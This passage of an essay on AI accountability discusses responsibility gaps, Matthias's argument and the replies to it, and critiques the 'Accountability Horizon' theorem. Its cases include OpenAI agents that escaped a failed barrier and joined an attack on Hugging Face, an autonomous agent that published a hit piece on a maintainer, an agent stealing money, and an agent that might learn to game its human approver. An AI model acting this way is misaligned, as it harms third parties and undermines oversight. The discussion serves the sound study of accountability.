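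Schmitz and Bryson use the term *ethics sink* for an arrangement that hides a lack of human responsibility because people mistakenly treat the software as a moral agent. An office creates one if it apologizes for "the AI's decision" and nobody asks who chose the system. They argue that this results from how people design systems and institutions and is not an unavoidable effect of AI. To prevent it, they propose three rules:

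- Keep clear and just human lines of accountability for every decision that involves AI.
- Make sure that people can check whether the system's output is correct.
- Use AI only where it doesn't stop the bureaucracy from carrying out the law faithfully or from providing long-term stability.

The rule about stability reflects the value of having officials with different consciences, because some of them question a bad instruction or report it to outsiders. An office that replaces them with one AI system may lose this protection. For example, most of the OpenAI agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face.

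The rule about checking is the hardest to follow. Schmitz and Bryson point out that people can check a result without understanding how the software produced it. If a system marks where two documents disagree, an official can read both and see whether the marks are right. They conclude that such checks are always feasible in a bureaucracy. That is too optimistic for an office that makes more decisions than its staff can review, like the bank with 600 loan applications an hour.

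The argument also depends partly on the need for a mandate from voters, so it doesn't fully apply to private companies. A furniture company doesn't need such a mandate to pay its suppliers. The reasons for holding its managers accountable are more ordinary, such as compensating victims and discouraging carelessness.

Frimpong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence on Trial*, proposes that companies and public agencies each name an "Ultimate AI Accountability Owner" before using an AI system. This person or role would have the authority to approve and oversee the system, and would bear final accountability for its design, deployment, operation and liability. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but the proposal resembles the UK's regime for senior managers in finance, and it would make it harder for people in a large organization to shift blame to one another.

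One person seldom controls all four of those areas, which weakens the argument. The furniture company's finance director can refuse to use an agent, but she can't retrain the developer's model. If she had to answer for the model's design, she could be punished for choices she had no discretion over. It would be fairer for the developer and the deployer each to name someone to answer for the part they control.

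### A fine when no individual is to blame

The premise that organizations answer only through people seems to conflict with how regulators treat companies. Suppose a regulator fines the furniture company $200,000 because its procedures let forged invoices through. The regulator's investigators find that the IT manager, the supervisor and the finance director each made a small, understandable mistake, and that none deserves punishment. This is realistic, since even US prosecutors who settle with companies often charge no individual.

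This case is a counterexample to the argument if human accountability means that some individual deserves blame for every wrong. But people still do everything that accountability requires of the company. The finance director explains what happened, the board changes the procedures, and the shareholders bear the loss.

The link is weaker than it looks because the shareholders lose $200,000 without being asked to explain anything, while the director who does the explaining may lose nothing. The arrangement still works because the shareholders can replace the board, and the board can replace the director. If a company had no members and followed an AI system's instructions, nobody would have that power.

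The link to human accountability is meaningful only if it leads to people who had some power over the system and whom a forum can question, penalize or order to change it. It isn't enough that people always suffer the losses. If it were, even an earthquake would be "accountable" through people. When an AI agent with no known operator steals $300,000, the people who lose the money are its victims.

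### Acts that nobody authorized

People also granted every AI system its authority, because nothing else could have. But this premise is of limited use, because AI systems often do the most harm when they exceed their authority. If people had to answer only for what they authorized, OpenAI would not have to answer for any part of the attack on Hugging Face.

The argument works better if it is about the capability people gave the agents. People built OpenAI's agents, started them and ran them behind a barrier that failed. They can answer for giving the agents that capability even though they never approved its use against another company, just as a kennel manager may have to explain why a gate was easy to leave open.

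### Matthias's responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people can fairly be responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough, and that giving the machine its power does not by itself make them responsible. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually can predict and control it well enough. For example, a manufacturer is responsible for a faulty brake, and a driver for using a working brake too late.

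If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, the manufacturer no longer determines how it behaves, and the operator can't predict what it will have learned. If it causes harm, neither of them seems responsible. Matthias called this a *responsibility gap*. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarizes the dilemma as society's choice between banning such machines and accepting that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. The paper extends the argument to AI agents, because none of the users, developers, deployers or third parties has complete control over what an agent does.

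But complete control is too strict a standard. We hold dog owners and employers to account even though they don't have complete control over their dogs or employees. A company that can't predict what its agent will do usually knows that it can't, so it can answer for the decision to use the agent anyway. Matthias's argument is strongest when a harm would have surprised even a careful person.

It also helps to ask what exactly is missing. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four gaps in 2021:

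- *Culpability*: nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- *Moral accountability*: nobody can explain to the people affected why it happened.
- *Public accountability*: nobody can explain it to a public forum, such as a parliament.
- *Active responsibility*: nobody has taken on the duty to prevent such harm.

The fined furniture company has only a gap in culpability. Its director can explain the payments to the supplier and the regulator, and the company can assign someone to prevent more of them.

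### Replies to Matthias

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) divides writers on responsibility gaps into "fatalists" such as Matthias, who think the gap can't be closed, and "deflationists" such as Peter Königs, who doubt that it is a serious problem. In a 2022 article, Königs challenged those who worry about responsibility gaps to say more precisely when the gaps occur and why they would be bad.

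The second challenge is a good one, because people already accept some harms for which nobody deserves blame. If a driver has a heart attack that no doctor could have foreseen and hits a parked car, there is no one to punish, and few people think this threatens society. Victims may still need money, but compensation doesn't require blame. Under the UK's rules for self-driving cars, for instance, an insurer pays the victim before anyone works out who was at fault.

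This reply is less convincing when it comes to deterrence. Unlike excusing a driver who has a heart attack, holding nobody accountable for an AI system's unexpected behaviour would give companies less reason to find out what their systems might do.

Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that responsibility is a flexible set of practices that can accommodate new technology. These practices include forward-looking correction as well as blame. After the forged invoice, the furniture company can change its agent's instructions and promise the supplier that a person will check every new account number, even if nobody was at fault.

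That gives someone a duty to the supplier, which is better than no one having a duty. But correction makes a company accountable only if somebody else can insist on it. OpenAI corrected a good deal after the attack on Hugging Face, but mostly on terms it set itself. Correction may also disappoint a victim who wants to know who wronged her.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap "a mirage". It argues that a system either has the full capacity to govern itself by norms or has none of it, and that AI systems that work by optimization have none. On this view, all responsibility stays with the people who design, deploy and operate these systems.

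The argument's last step doesn't follow. Lightning can't bear responsibility either, but that doesn't make a person responsible for every fire it starts. Holding people responsible for what an AI system did requires showing what they did wrong, or why they should be liable even if they did nothing wrong. This is usually easier than with lightning, because people chose to build and run the system.

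### An operator who stayed anonymous

Even when people have plainly done something they should answer for, a forum may not be able to find them. The clearest real example is the OpenClaw agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer. Shambaugh studied the agent's activity in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing its 1,100-word attack on him eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, though he couldn't rule out that its operator had told it to retaliate against people who got in its way.

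The operator came forward in mid-February 2026 but remained anonymous. According to The Decoder, he called the agent a "social experiment", apologized, and said he had not commissioned the post or read it before publication.

A person was behind the agent all along, as the argument predicts. But he chose whether to come forward, and anonymity protected him from most consequences, so no forum really held him to account.

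Another mistake in the same affair shows how much the operator's anonymity mattered. A reporter at the news site Ars Technica used AI to write about the attack and published quotations from Shambaugh that the AI had invented. The site admitted this and the reporter apologized. More than 1,300 comments appeared under the site's statement, and, as Shambaugh points out, the commenters knew whom to be unhappy with. In both cases an AI system had written something false or damaging about Shambaugh, but the reporter, unlike the operator, was publicly known and had an employer.

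Nguyen and colleagues compare being accountable to being a company director. Nobody becomes a director just by being good at business, because the position exists only under rules that create it and define who can hold it. They argue that an operator can likewise answer for an agent only if an institution gives him that role. Shambaugh wants rules that would give operators this role by making them liable and letting others trace an agent to its owner. He wants online platforms to enforce those rules.

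The claim that a forum can always hold people to account is therefore false for systems already in use. A weaker version is plausible: before people release an AI system, they can usually arrange for someone to answer for it. It may be too late once an unregistered copy is running on rented servers.

### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to have proved mathematically that in some groups where people and AI agents influence one another in a loop, nobody can allocate responsibility properly, even if every member is known. Their hospital example has a loop of three members. A diagnostic model informs a second model that recommends treatments, a doctor reviews the recommendations, and her updates go back to the diagnostic model.

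They set out four axioms that any legitimate division of responsibility for an outcome must satisfy:

- *Attributability*: a member can bear responsibility only if its actions affected the probability of the outcome.
- *Foreseeability bound*: a member's share of responsibility can't exceed the probability it could have given to the outcome in advance, knowing what it knew and what it was about to do.
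- *Non-vacuity*: at least one member's share must reach some minimum.
- *Completeness*: the shares must add up to 1, or 100%.

They also score each AI agent's autonomy from 0 to 1. *Executive autonomy* is how often the agent acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve. *Epistemic autonomy* is the share of the agent's beliefs that is independent of the supervisor's. *Compound autonomy* is the product of the two, so an agent that scores 0.9 on both has a compound autonomy of 0.81.

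Let *n* be the number of members in the smallest loop that contains both people and AI agents, and let *a* be the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in such loops. The proof has four steps:

1. Some outcomes depend only on what the members of the loop do. By attributability, nobody outside the loop can bear responsibility for them.
2. To foresee such an outcome, each member would have to predict what autonomous agents will do. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can therefore give it a probability above 1 − *a*. By the foreseeability bound, no member's share can be larger than that either.
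3. The *n* shares together can't exceed *n* × (1 − *a*).
4. Completeness requires a total of 1. This is impossible if *n* × (1 − *a*) is less than 1, which is the case whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold 1 − 1/*n* is called the "Accountability Horizon". For a loop of three members, it is about 0.67. If their compound autonomy is 0.81, each member can bear at most 0.19 of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 0.57, so at least 0.43 belongs to nobody. The proof doesn't use the non-vacuity axiom.

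The table compares this case with examples from the paper, all of which have a smallest loop of three.

| Group | Compound autonomy | Most each member can bear | Most all three can bear | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.175 | 0.825 | 2.475 | 0 |
| Trading firm | 0.621 | 0.379 | 1.137 | 0 |
| Trading firm with more autonomous agents | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| Agents that score 0.9 on both measures | 0.810 | 0.190 | 0.570 | 0.430 |

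If the theorem is right, no audit or oversight board can solve the problem while the agents stay equally autonomous. An organization would have to make its agents less autonomous, leave some responsibility unassigned, or hold people responsible beyond what they caused or could foresee. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions of members instead of individuals, but leave the details to a later paper. They also say a group can always allocate responsibility if it has no such loop, as in an office where officials review the AI systems' work and the systems don't react to the reviews.

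The argument implies that an organization could close a gap in responsibility by adding members to the loop. At a compound autonomy of 0.81, each member can bear at most 0.19 of the responsibility, so three members leave 43% of it unassigned, but six could bear up to 6 × 0.19 = 1.14, which is more than enough. This implication is suspect because studies of the problem of many hands have found that responsibility becomes harder to assign as more people contribute to a decision.

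### A drunk driver with a 1% chance of crashing

The problem lies mainly in the foreseeability bound. Suppose a drunk man drives home alone, with a 1% chance of crashing, and hits a parked car. Under this axiom, he can bear at most 1% of the responsibility. Nobody else contributed to the crash, so attributability rules out everyone else, and the other 99% belongs to nobody. This case involves no AI system and no loop. A court would hold him responsible for all the damage, because the 1% measures how risky his driving was, not how much of the crash he caused.

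The paper's own examples show that this is a fair reading of the axiom. To demonstrate that the axioms are independent, Tibebu and Shemtaga describe a member who could foresee an outcome with probability 0.3 but bears half of the responsibility, which they count as a violation of the bound. In another example, 100 members each foresee the outcome with probability 0.01 and each bear a share of 0.01. The shares add up to 1 only because there are 100 members. With 50 members, half of the responsibility would be unassigned, and a single member would be in the same position as the drunk driver.

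Tibebu and Shemtaga say that responsibility can always be assigned below the threshold by dividing it in proportion to what each member foresaw. For the driver, this method gives a share of 100%, which breaks the 1% limit. They avoid the problem by asserting that the probabilities the members foresee must add up to at least 1. They support this with a legal test for whether someone's conduct was among the causes of a harm, but that test doesn't cover how likely anyone thought the harm was. The driver caused the whole crash but could foresee it with a probability of only 1%. So the threshold doesn't separate cases where the axioms can all hold from cases where they can't.

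The proof also has a gap. Tibebu and Shemtaga infer that because the members don't know what the AI agents will do, they can't give the outcome a high probability. But an outcome can be very likely even if nobody can predict the steps that lead to it. A gambler can't predict a single spin of a roulette wheel, yet she can be almost certain that she will lose money if she plays every night for a year. Similarly, a firm might be 90% sure that its erratic trading agents will lose money, but at a compound autonomy of 0.81, the theorem would cap its confidence at 19%. One formula in the paper's appendix includes how likely the outcome was to begin with, but the final result leaves it out.

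The law doesn't generally accept the foreseeability bound. Strict liability is incompatible with it. If one kettle in a million explodes because of a manufacturing defect, the manufacturer owes the injured buyer full compensation, not a millionth of it. In negligence, foreseeability is a threshold, so a defendant who should have foreseen the type of harm can be liable for all of it. Under joint and several liability, courts can also hold each wrongdoer liable to the victim for all of a harm that several caused together. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this rule in support of completeness, but it conflicts with their bound.

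The result looks much less alarming with a threshold instead of a cap. The members of the loop with 43% unassigned responsibility could each foresee the outcome with a probability of up to 19%. A doctor who knew of a 19% risk that a wrong prescription would kill a patient, and did nothing, would bear considerable responsibility.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions. But their program calculated the unassigned share from the theorem's formula, so the test could show only that the program and the mathematics agree. They acknowledge that the test doesn't show whether the model fits real systems. Nobody has yet measured these kinds of autonomy in a working deployment, and the numbers for the hospital and the trading firm are invented.

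The theorem therefore supports the claim that dividing responsibility strictly by what each group member foresaw would leave many harms partly unassigned, with or without AI. It doesn't prove that accountability is impossible for highly autonomous groups.

The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. Tibebu and Shemtaga recommend that AI agents not observe and adapt to their human reviewers' responses while a decision is under way. If the furniture company's agent could learn which payments the clerk tends to approve, it might start presenting every payment in the way that gets her approval, and her click would be weaker evidence that the invoice was genuine.
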